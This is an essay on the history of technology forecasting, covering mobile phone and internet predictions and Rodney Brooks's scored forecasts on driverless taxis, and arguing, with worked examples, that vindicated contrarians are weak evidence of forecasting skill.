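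The consultants McKinsey are said to have told AT&T in 1980 to expect 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats this and adds that McKinsey thought the technology not worth pursuing. But in the mid-1990s Sheth and Sisodia attributed the figure to a forecast that AT&T's own Bell Labs had made about ten years earlier. *The Development of Cellular Phones* dates it to AT&T in 1983, and So What?, in *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, says McKinsey's forecast was for the whole world. According to LittleSis' *McCaw Cellular*, the cable-television owner Craig McCaw read the number in an AT&T document in 1981, which would rule out 1983. Until someone produces that document, it is safest to call the figure an AT&T forecast from about 1980, possibly by McKinsey.

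The FCC, the US communications regulator, counted 109.5 million mobile phone subscribers in December 2000, about 39% of the population and 122 times the forecast of about 900,000. The number of American subscribers had passed a million by 1987, already more than the forecast for 2000.

The forecast seems to reflect what most people thought. In 1995 the FCC reviewed its 1981 licensing decisions and concluded that nobody in 1981 had predicted how popular cellular service would become. Operators were cautious too. Gregson reports in *Cellular licenses* that when the first commercial network opened in Chicago in October 1983, its backers projected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year and had 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week.

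AT&T's low forecast made sense for the phones of the time, but its forecasters, like Preece, assumed the product would not change. A mobile phone cost about $1,000 in 1987, and Sheth and Sisodia put the typical monthly bill in 1985 at $197. At those prices the possible users were executives who spent much of the day in their cars. By the mid-1990s the bill had fallen to about $70 and companies were giving many phones away to win subscribers. Businesses bought 71% of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users were the larger group.

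McCaw was more optimistic about mobile phones than the consensus. He found licences on sale for $4.50 per resident of the area they covered and started buying them. AT&T bought his company in 1994 for about $11.5 billion.

By then forecasters had learned to expect growth, and they were still too low. World subscribers had grown by about 50% a year since 1991, to 54.9 million at the end of 1994. Shosteck (1995), in *The Continuing Expansion of World Wireless Subscribers*, worked out what four growth rates would give by the end of 2000:

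| Growth per year | World subscribers, end of 2000 |
|---|---|
| 35% | 332 million |
| 40% | 413 million |
| 45% | 511 million |
| 50% (the past rate) | 625 million |

The actual figure was about 740 million, which required growth of 54% a year. Extrapolating the trend gave a forecast 15% too low, and every more cautious assumption gave a worse one. The closest forecast in Shosteck's article came from Michael Vadon, a London consultant, who thought the total could approach 800 million. But his reasoning was poor, because he and Shosteck expected much of the growth to come from radio links replacing the copper wire to fixed telephones in poorer countries, and nearly all of it came from mobile phones.

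### Videotex, interactive television and the internet

Well before the internet was open to the public, many companies expected people to shop and get information through a screen at home. The first version was videotex, which sent pages of text over the telephone line to a terminal or television set. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a research group working for the National Science Foundation, suggested that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. The newspaper group Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million.

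In August 2000, 42% of American households had internet access. The Institute had forecast almost exactly that share, but for videotex, so whether it was right depends on whether the forecast was about the technology itself or about what people would do with it. Most of the companies that invested in videotex lost their money.

In the early 1990s the favoured forecast was interactive television, in which cable and telephone companies would send films and shopping to a set-top box. Time Warner opened the most ambitious trial in Orlando, Florida, in December 1994. It reached about 4,000 homes and closed in 1997. Bill Gates described video on demand in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, and Quartz, which reviewed 25 forecasts from the mid-1990s, counts this among the ones he got right. But he too expected cable and telephone companies to provide it. Netflix began streaming over the internet in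 2007.

Jim Clark had founded Silicon Graphics, which supplied equipment for the Orlando trial, but he chose the World Wide Web instead. He left in early 1994 to start Netscape, which made a web browser. Netscape's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading in August 1995.

Clark's bet was contrarian at the time. According to Quartz, many technically informed people thought in 1993 that the internet would remain a tool for researchers. It grew from about 14 million users that year to 361 million in 2000, more than even most of its advocates had predicted, and to nearly two billion by 2010. Extrapolating the early growth would have been no more accurate in the long run. Users multiplied by about 26 between 1993 and 2000, and the same growth over the next seven years would have put 9.3 billion people online in 2007, when the world's population was 6.7 billion.

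Elon University and the Pew Internet project have collected more than 4,000 early predictions about the internet in a public database, with the date, author and context of each. A post on ibiblio, an online library, compares the project to Pool's study of the telephone, except that the collectors started earlier in the technology's life. Because the entries were chosen by date instead of fame, they are a better sample than a list of famously wrong predictions. But many of them can't be scored as right or wrong. One from 1993, which Elon University files under the congressman Edward Markey, is advice rather than a prediction. In it, he urges the government to "recognize the role that wireless communications will play" and release more radio spectrum.

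### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, attacked the excitement about the internet in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher and no computer network would change the way government works. He also dismissed online shopping, arguing that people wanted to handle the goods and deal with a salesperson, and that there was no safe way to pay.

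Quartz is too harsh in marking all of these claims by Stoll wrong. He was right that CD-ROMs wouldn't replace teachers, as Quartz concedes in its own account of online learning. His other claims took time to be proved wrong. Online sales were only about 1% of American retail trade in 2000 and under 5% in 2010, and American newspapers earned more from advertising in 2000 than in 1995. In 2000 one could fairly have said that Stoll was wrong about how many people would use the internet but right so far about shops and newspapers. He later counted the article among his most public "mistakes, flubs, and howlers".

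Robert Metcalfe, who helped to invent Ethernet, made a much more precise forecast. In December 1995 he predicted in the trade paper *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He thought traffic and security failures would overwhelm it, and promised to eat the column if he was wrong. There were some bad failures that year, including a 19-hour outage in August that cut off about six million subscribers to the online service AOL, but the internet as a whole kept running. In 1997 Metcalfe blended the column with water and ate it in front of a conference. His forecast could be checked within a year, unlike most forecasts of doom. Read as a statement of near certainty, it would get a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible.

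In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Red Herring*, a technology business magazine, that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. He added that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. He later explained that he had meant to be fun and provocative. His growth forecast soon proved wrong, as the share of American households online rose from 26% in December 1998 to 50% in September 2001.

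The economic half of Krugman's forecast is harder to score. Productivity growth in the United States roughly doubled in the decade after 1995, but economists credit much of that to computers and better management, and nobody has cleanly separated the internet's share. His pessimism did better as advice to investors. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index more than doubled after June 1998, but by October 2002 it was about 40% below its level when he wrote.

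### Too many cables

The prices of 1999 and 2000 depended on a belief about traffic. Telephone executives, above all at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Commerce Department put the figure in a report of April 1998. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of

$$2^{365/100} \approx 12.6$$

in a year, and about 2,000 in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, who later wrote *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, went looking for the measurements. With his colleague Kerry Coffman he gathered figures from the networks themselves, and in 1998 they reported that traffic was roughly doubling each year. That is a factor of eight in three years.

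The claim had some basis, since traffic did grow about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to the public. Executives kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed, and companies laid fibre-optic cable to match. Revenue never grew nearly that fast. The FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium*, an optimistic report on the boom, put the growth of communications services at 17% over the two years from 1996 to 1998. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and much of the new fibre lay unused for years.

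Mobile companies made a similar mistake about data. In 2000 the British government sold licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry the internet to phones, for £22.5 billion, and Germany's sale raised about €50 billion. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* urged the United States to follow quickly. According to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, the industry was still waiting early in 2001 for the "hockey stick", a widely forecast sudden rise in use. strategy+business attributed the delay to small screens and to customers who wouldn't pay for experimental services. Use of mobile data rose sharply after the iPhone appeared in 2007, too late for many of the companies that had paid for the licences.

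At a trade show in 2003, John Zeglis, the head of AT&T Wireless, admitted his industry's excesses in general but pleaded "not guilty" to hype about subscriber numbers, which had risen as promised (ADTmag, *ATT CEO aims to convert wireless cynics*, 2003). By then, the industry's forecasts were about right for the number of users but far too high for their spending.

### Eleven forecasts

| Forecast and date | Consensus then, and the evidence | Direction | Outcome | Time until clear |
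|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's PC team: a million sold in three years, 1981 | 200,000, by IBM's planners | Optimistic | Right | 3 years |
| Kildall: IBM will do badly in small computers, 1980–81 | A strong entrant; rivals and suppliers prepared for it | Sceptical | Wrong | 2 years |
| Olsen: home computers sit unused, 1982 | A boom, by sales and growth forecasts | Sceptical | Right for about ten years, then wrong | 2 years to look right, 18 to look wrong |
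| Olsen: PCs will fail in business, 1983 | Businesses were buying them, by IBM's sales | Sceptical | Wrong | A few years |
| McCaw: cellular licences are cheap, from 1981 | 900,000 users by 2000, in AT&T's document | Optimistic | Right | 6 years |
| Clark: a web browser, 1994 | Interactive television, by company spending | Optimistic | Right | 2 to 3 years |
| Vadon: up to 800 million wireless subscribers by 2000, 1995 | 400 to 600 million, by Shosteck's growth rates | Optimistic | Nearly right, for the wrong reason | 5 years |
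| Stoll: the internet won't change shops, news or government, 1995 | It will, in the press; thin evidence | Sceptical | Mostly wrong | 5 to 15 years |
| Metcalfe: the internet will collapse in 1996, 1995 | Continued growth, by share prices | Sceptical | Wrong | 1 year |
| Krugman: no bigger than the fax machine, 1998 | Large effects, by share prices | Sceptical | Wrong on users, unclear on the economy | 3 years for users |
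| Odlyzko: traffic doubles yearly, 1998 | Every 100 days, by industry and government | Sceptical | Right | 2 to 4 years |

All four optimistic dissents came true. Of the seven sceptical ones, only Odlyzko's was right and stayed right, though Olsen's about computers in the home was right for a while. The comparison is unfair to sceptics, since computers, mobile phones and the internet are on the list because nearly everyone now uses them. Quartz's collection also includes the widespread expectation in 1993 and 1994 that virtual reality headsets would be commonplace within about ten years. They were still not commonplace thirty years later, so a sceptic would have been right.

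The two sceptics who did well also based their claims on what had already happened. Odlyzko measured existing traffic, and Olsen described machines that people had bought and put away. Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman started from real faults in the internet of their day, then forecast that those faults would hold it back.

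## Case history: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a fairer test of sceptics than electricity, telephones or the internet. Nearly everyone now uses those technologies, so the people who doubted them look foolish, but nobody yet knows how far self-driving cars will spread. In 2016 the prevailing view was that self-driving cars were a few years away, while contrarians expected a long wait.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has publicly scored it every year since. Brooks once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration.

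### What people expected in 2016

Ford said in August 2016 that it would have taxis without steering wheels on the road in 2021. That September, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in crowded cities in 2019.

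In March 2017 Brooks copied a list of about twenty such forecasts, mostly by executives, from a website that collected them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 of the 20 were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true. The earliest was Audi's, for 2017. His total has varied between 20 and 23 across scorecards, partly because a few forecasts didn't fit on his slide, but he has never found one that came true.

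A more lenient scorer might count one or two forecasts from that period as correct. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, said in 2015 that driverless cars would be in use all over the world by 2025, and by then people in several American and Chinese cities could hail one. But many of the executives promised cars that customers could buy, and those forecasts were wrong by any definition.

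Executives also have reasons to name early dates, which can attract investors and engineers. People with less at stake expected a slower change. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote in January 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. Machine-learning researchers surveyed that year by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a median estimate of 2027 for when AI would drive a truck better than a person. Investors' expectations were closer to the executives'. In August 2018 the bank Morgan Stanley valued Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, at $175 billion, then cut the figure to $105 billion a year later.

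The consensus was roughly that the first driverless taxis would arrive by about 2020 and that driverless cars would spread through the 2020s and 2030s. Brooks disagreed mildly about when the first service would open and much more strongly about how fast services would multiply.

### Brooks's forecasts, one at a time

Brooks wrote most of his forecasts in the form "no earlier than" a given date. Such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that date, so someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would do well for as long as the technology didn't work. The timing error is more informative than whether the forecast failed.

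Brooks's first forecast was that a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day would open in a major US city no earlier than 2021. (*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) gives 2022 in its table, and later tables give 2021, but the forecast holds with either date.) Waymo came closest to proving him wrong. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with fewer than 300,000 people. If Chandler counts as a major city, Brooks was three months too pessimistic.

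GM's subsidiary Cruise fits his description much better. It began giving free rides in San Francisco in February 2022, mostly late at night and to people on a waiting list (Yellig, *GM's Cruise Launches Driverless Taxi Service in San Francisco*, 2022). California allowed it to charge for rides that June (Fortune, *Cruise taxis can now charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco*, 2022). ZME Science (2022) put the fleet at 30 cars, which kept to quieter areas and stayed off the road in heavy rain or fog. The timing error was plus one year.

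Brooks's second forecast was that services would cover a wider area in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it reached 14 on 1 September 2026 by adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa. It already had 11 before that day, so it reached ten earlier in 2026, and the timing error was again plus one year. Brooks also expected the same cars to operate with drivers at other times, which Waymo's don't.

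The table compares estimates of Waymo's fleet that Brooks quotes for August 2025 with estimates from Bloomberg a year later, cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026).

| City | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 |
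| Nine newer cities | none | about 700 |
| Total | about 1,840 | at least 3,800 |

The newer services are small, and Waymo usually opens them first to people who have signed up in advance. It opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month it was expanding its territory in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

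Californian regulators publish the best figures on use. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, apparently in part because Waymo stopped using freeways from May to the end of July. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month nationwide is probably too high, since it appears to mistake California's total for the San Francisco area's. Scaling California's September total up to Waymo's national fleet gives a little under three million.

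Brooks's third forecast was that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo went from five cities to 14 in 2026. If it adds another nine in 2027, it will be in 23, and if it grows by the same ratio, it will be in 39. Brooks is therefore almost certain to be right, but at the faster rate Waymo would reach its fiftieth city early in 2028, only a few months after the earliest date he gave.

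Other companies are unlikely to close the gap with Waymo. Amazon's Zoox runs small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla has grown quickly from a very small base. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) reports that in June 2026 only about 20 Tesla cars were running without staff on board, all in Austin, where Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had planned a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025. Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos.

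Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without safety staff by late July and over a million by early September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December the company announced ten million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include miles with staff on board, and cites an outside count of more than 1,300 vehicles. Brooks's claim in January that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" now looks doubtful.

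China's services don't affect Brooks's score, because his forecasts covered only American cities, but they show that companies other than Waymo can run driverless services. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run cars without drivers.

Brooks's fourth forecast was that no service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, as ordinary taxis do, before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight years before that date. The following January, Brooks conceded that it "looks and feels like" the service he had described. He still objected that Waymo picks the spot where he gets in and rarely drops him at his own door, and that its staff help the cars remotely.

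### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. One talks to passengers. Another sends the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. The third is gig workers, who get around $20 for a job like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks argues that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean a car that needed no such help. He marks cases like Waymo's San Francisco service as "hemming and hawing", neither right nor wrong.

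His critics think he is protecting his score. In calvinfo's thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one commenter accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means handing the car back to full manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a critic complained that the standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it.

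Brooks set the condition in January 2019, before any company had opened a driverless service to the public. He added a note to his table saying that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". The note doesn't clearly cover Waymo's staff, who mostly advise the car while its software does the steering.

The usual technical standard, from the engineering society SAE International, supports Brooks's critics. It grades automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 car drives itself within a set area or in suitable conditions, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere. The 2021 edition allows a remote person to advise a level 4 car without counting as its driver. Brooks says that level 4 was supposed to mean more than that.

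Brooks's better argument is that driverless taxis are meant to save drivers' wages, and remote staff use up some of that saving. How much depends on how often the cars need help. In January 2026 he wrote that they were believed to need it every few miles. That was true of Cruise, whose cars needed it about every five miles in 2023. But by Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. The count may miss advice given to cars that didn't stop. Even so, if each stop took someone ten minutes, about a dozen people working at any moment would have been enough for the whole state.

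On some days the cars need more help than that average. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Help per mile also stayed flat between the second and third quarters, so the work grows with the fleet.

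In the summer of 2026 Brooks agreed to relax his rule for the 50-city forecast and count services with remote help, though not those with a safety driver in the front seat. The table shows how all four forecasts score under the old and new rules.

| Forecast | If remote help disqualifies a service | If it doesn't | Timing error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted service, not before 2021 | Right; hasn't happened | Right; 2022 | +1 year |
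| Ten major cities, not before 2025 | Right; hasn't happened | Right; 2026 | +1 year |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, not before 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right | At least 0 |
| Free choice of pick-up point, not before 2032 | Open | Wrong; 2024 | −8 years |

The definition changes the result for only one forecast in four. The strict definition also helps Brooks less than his critics suppose, because if no driverless service exists even now, his dates for the first two forecasts were too early by at least five years and one year respectively. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) already expected the first date to prove "wildly optimistic". Under the looser definition, he made one bad miss but two forecasts that were within a year, which is much better evidence of skill.

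Some of his other forecasts were too optimistic. He expected special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021 and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. Neither exists, and he has asked whether he deserves credit, since nobody was working on them. His date for electric cars was also too early. One of his few forecasts with a deadline was that a major city would close an area to human drivers by 2031, and he now doubts it.

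### Other sceptics and optimists

The transport engineer Steven Shladover wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. It is too early to judge that forecast, but Waymo's success is consistent with it, because Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared. Readers who took him to mean that driverless taxis were sixty years away would have been badly wrong.

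In March 2019, the technology columnist Robert Cringely made a narrower forecast, that self-driving cars wouldn't reach the retail market that year and probably wouldn't be ready "for years to come" (BetaNews, *Prediction #4*, 2019). He was right, and Tesla still sells its system to car owners as "supervised". His reasons were weaker. He thought engineers had largely solved the technology ten years earlier, and on his own site he expected legal liability to be the obstacle (Cringely, 2019). But robotaxi companies have put cars on the road despite the liability, and Tesla was still waiting for better software in June 2026.

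Musk has made the most forecasts on the other side. According to *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (Hiltzik, 2024), he said in 2015 that the first fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. In April 2019 he said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, promised on Twitter to eat every one of them at the end of that year. There were none. In December 2026, the outside count was 1,300 vehicles, about 0.1% of his million.

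RethinkX, a research group co-founded by Tony Seba, dissented from the consensus with a forecast far more optimistic than even the executives'. It predicted in May 2017 that by 2030 fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by car. It argued that rides would become so cheap that most people would give up their cars. Fares haven't fallen that far, and there are only a few thousand self-driving taxis.

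Waymo has been both too optimistic and too cautious. It missed its planned commercial launch in 2018, according to *Robocars 2019 Year In Review*. In March 2018 it said that 20,000 Jaguars could give a million rides a day, but in September 2026 it was still giving fewer than 100,000. It has kept its recent promises, which look only a year ahead. It promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both, and it promised five for 2026 and opened nine.

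### How the verdict changed

In 2018 many readers thought Brooks was a pessimist, but in May 2019 he wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that scepticism about self-driving cars was "becoming the common wisdom". The month before, Ford's chief executive had said that his company had overestimated how soon they would arrive. Brooks's forecasts were therefore contrarian for little more than a year, and by 2020 they were the majority view.

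Opinion shifted again in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo put many driverless cars on San Francisco's streets. That October a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped its service. Hiltzik concluded in the *Los Angeles Times* in January 2024 that the sceptics had been "ultimately validated". GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

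Hiltzik was right about the executives' forecasts, since the dates they gave had passed. But Cruise's failure was weak evidence about robotaxis in general, because Waymo used different technology and continued to grow. A sceptic who took it as a sign that the whole industry would shrink was proved wrong within a year. By then sceptics were the majority, so those who expected Waymo to reach a dozen cities by 2026 were the contrarians.

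As of late 2026, the people who said in 2018 that driverless taxis would take longer than companies promised were right, but those who said the taxis wouldn't work in a busy city for many years were wrong, including Brooks in his fourth forecast.

### A tiny share of driving

Robotaxis are still at the very bottom of the S-curve. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven just over 200 million miles in total, about as many as Americans drive in half an hour. Even in California, where people drive more than 300 billion miles a year, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, about 0.04% of the state's total for the quarter. They had no passenger on board for 47.9% of those miles.

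If Waymo's cars in other states drive as much as those in California, the whole fleet covers about 240 million miles a year, or 0.007% of American driving. That share would have to grow more than tenfold every year to meet RethinkX's forecast of 95% by 2030. If it doubled every year, it would pass 1% in about seven years, and at 50% a year, the growth rate of California's rides, it would take twelve. Even if the share doubled every year, a sceptic who says today that robotaxis will never reach 1% of driving would look right until about 2033.

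## Why vindicated contrarians are weak evidence

Unlike self-driving cars, most of the older cases have a known outcome, but this creates a different problem. People remember the forecasts in these cases because of how they turned out.

*The Experts Speak*, the 1984 book to which O'Toole traced Ken Olsen's remark about home computers, is an extreme case. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky filled it with predictions that had proved wrong, so it includes people who doubted inventions that later succeeded but leaves out people who correctly doubted inventions that flopped.

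Jerker Denrell, a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, uses pop music to make the same point. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), he argues that people who thought Elvis or the Beatles would fail probably had sensible reasons, but their words were picked out afterwards. Anyone who had predicted that the Beatles would outsell every other act would have been right without good grounds. Academic studies can have the same fault. Denrell and Balázs Kovács found that studying only widely used practices and large, successful industries can produce patterns that aren't real.

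### A hundred technologies

Suppose that 100 new technologies appear and 10 of them succeed. A bold forecaster gives each one a 60% chance, a calibrated forecaster gives each one 10%, and a dismissive forecaster gives them no chance at all. None of the three can tell the good technologies from the bad ones. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| Forecaster | On the 10 successes | On the 90 failures | On all 100 |
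|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Calibrated (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Dismissive (0%) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The bold forecaster looks far better than the calibrated one on the ten successes, which are the ones people will remember, but is by far the worst of the three over the whole hundred. The bold forecaster beats the calibrated one in any collection where more than 35% of the technologies succeeded, so a history can mislead its readers even if it includes some failures.

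Sceptics can gain from selection too. The dismissive forecaster has a perfect score on the failures, so a book about videotex, the photophone and other failures would make this person look unusually perceptive. Even on all 100, this forecaster scores nearly as well as the calibrated one, because successes are rare.

The number of people making forecasts also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 dissenters, of whom 50 have real insight and are right 40% of the time, while the other 950 are guessing and are right 10% of the time. After one forecast each, 20 of the insightful dissenters and 95 of the guessers have been right, so a vindicated dissenter has a 17% chance of having real insight. That is up from 5% before the forecast, but still low. The chance rises to 46% after two correct forecasts in a row and 77% after three. Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to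 be a fluke, which is narrowly true in this example.

These calculations assume that each person made only one, two or three forecasts. Someone who has been right three times in thirty attempts has done as well as the average guesser, but an admirer who hears only about the three successes can't know that.

### When a hit counts against the forecaster

In the example above, a correct dissent is weak evidence in the forecaster's favour. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that it can even be evidence of poor judgment. Their formal model concerns how people react to a promising but unreliable signal, such as strong early sales. Because big hits are rare, a sensible forecaster who sees the signal raises the forecast only part of the way. A forecaster who forgets how rare hits are predicts them too often, and so correctly predicts more of them. In NYU Stern's *The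 Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang, a management professor at NYU, describes such people as "irrational forecasters" who overreact to signals.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Let a product's success $Y$ follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call it a big hit if $Y$ is above 2, which happens about 23 times in 1,000. The forecaster sees a signal $S = Y + e$, where $e$ is random noise with variance $v$. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

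$$\frac{S}{1+v}$$

If the noise varies as much as success does ($v = 1$), the best forecast is half the signal. The overreactor sees the same noisy signal but forecasts its full value. A third forecaster has much better information ($v = 0.1$) and weights it correctly.

| | Sensible, poor information | Overreactor, poor information | Sensible, good information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big hits predicted, per 1,000 products | 2 | 79 | 18 |
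| Share of those predictions that come true | 61% | 18% | 79% |
| Share of actual big hits predicted | 6% | 64% | 62% |
| Average squared error | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The overreactor correctly predicts ten times as many big hits as the sensible forecaster with the same information, but has twice the squared error. If the two types are equally common and an observer knows only that someone correctly predicted a big hit, there is about a 91% chance that this person is an overreactor.

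Adding the well-informed forecaster changes the conclusion. This forecaster catches almost the same share of hits as the overreactor, so the two can't be told apart by their hits alone. They differ in their false alarms, because most of the big hits the well-informed forecaster predicts happen and most of those the overreactor predicts don't. Whether a famous success counts for or against someone therefore depends on whether well-informed forecasters or overreactors are more common among people who make bold predictions, and a list of successes doesn't show that.

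Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and the results agreed with the model. On average, the people whose wild predictions came true were the worst predictors. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell adds that the people who made wild predictions had a high tolerance for risk and for standing apart from others.

### The Wall Street Journal's economists

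The field data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey of about 50 economists. According to a *Boston Globe* article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined "extreme" as at least 20% above or below the average prediction. They compared how often each economist had correctly called an extreme outcome with that economist's overall accuracy.

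The economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. This economist's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Across the whole panel, economists who were more successful at extreme calls tended to have larger average errors (a correlation of 0.53). Success at extreme calls would account for about 28% of the variation in error.

Denrell's favourite example is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, from which he reasoned that people must have plenty of money. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 for accuracy.

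A reviewer on Daily Speculations, a website for traders, fairly complained that the study covered only three years, and that those were about ten years old by the time the *Harvard Business Review* took it up. Between 2002 and 2005 American interest rates made one big turn, when the Federal Reserve cut its main rate to 1% in June 2003 and started to raise it a year later. A single long-held opinion could therefore produce several correct extreme forecasts. The 20% rule also sets a low bar when rates are so low. If the average forecast was 1%, a forecast of 1.3% counted as extreme, though it was a much milder dissent than Edison's in 1878.

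The reviewer also objected to the measure itself, because people who make many extreme forecasts will naturally have larger errors. That is true, but it is more or less Denrell and Fang's point, since the public hears about the hits and not the errors that came with them. A better objection is that the measure seems to credit any forecast far from the average when the outcome was also far from it, so someone who greatly overestimated the outcome could count as having predicted the event. That would make the correlation look stronger than it should.

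Later data partly support the result. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, a study of stock-market forecasts from February 2004 to June 2010, found that survey respondents whose forecasts varied more also had larger errors. The study covers a longer and much more turbulent period, including the 2008 crash, but it tests only whether forecasters with volatile predictions are inaccurate, not whether those who correctly predicted a surprise are.

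Judgment may not be the whole explanation either. Denrell says he and Fang chose these economists because, unlike television pundits, they had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce's study of the same panel, *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004), cites research suggesting that professional forecasters may have reasons to be more extreme than accuracy requires. An economist who wants newspaper coverage might publish a forecast knowing it is too high. Whether the error is deliberate makes little difference to readers deciding whom to believe, because the forecast is just as bad.

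### The forecaster's dilemma

In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked, in a column that Scientific American quotes, that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". Anyone who looked only at the five recessions would have found that the indexes predicted them all, and would have missed the four false alarms.

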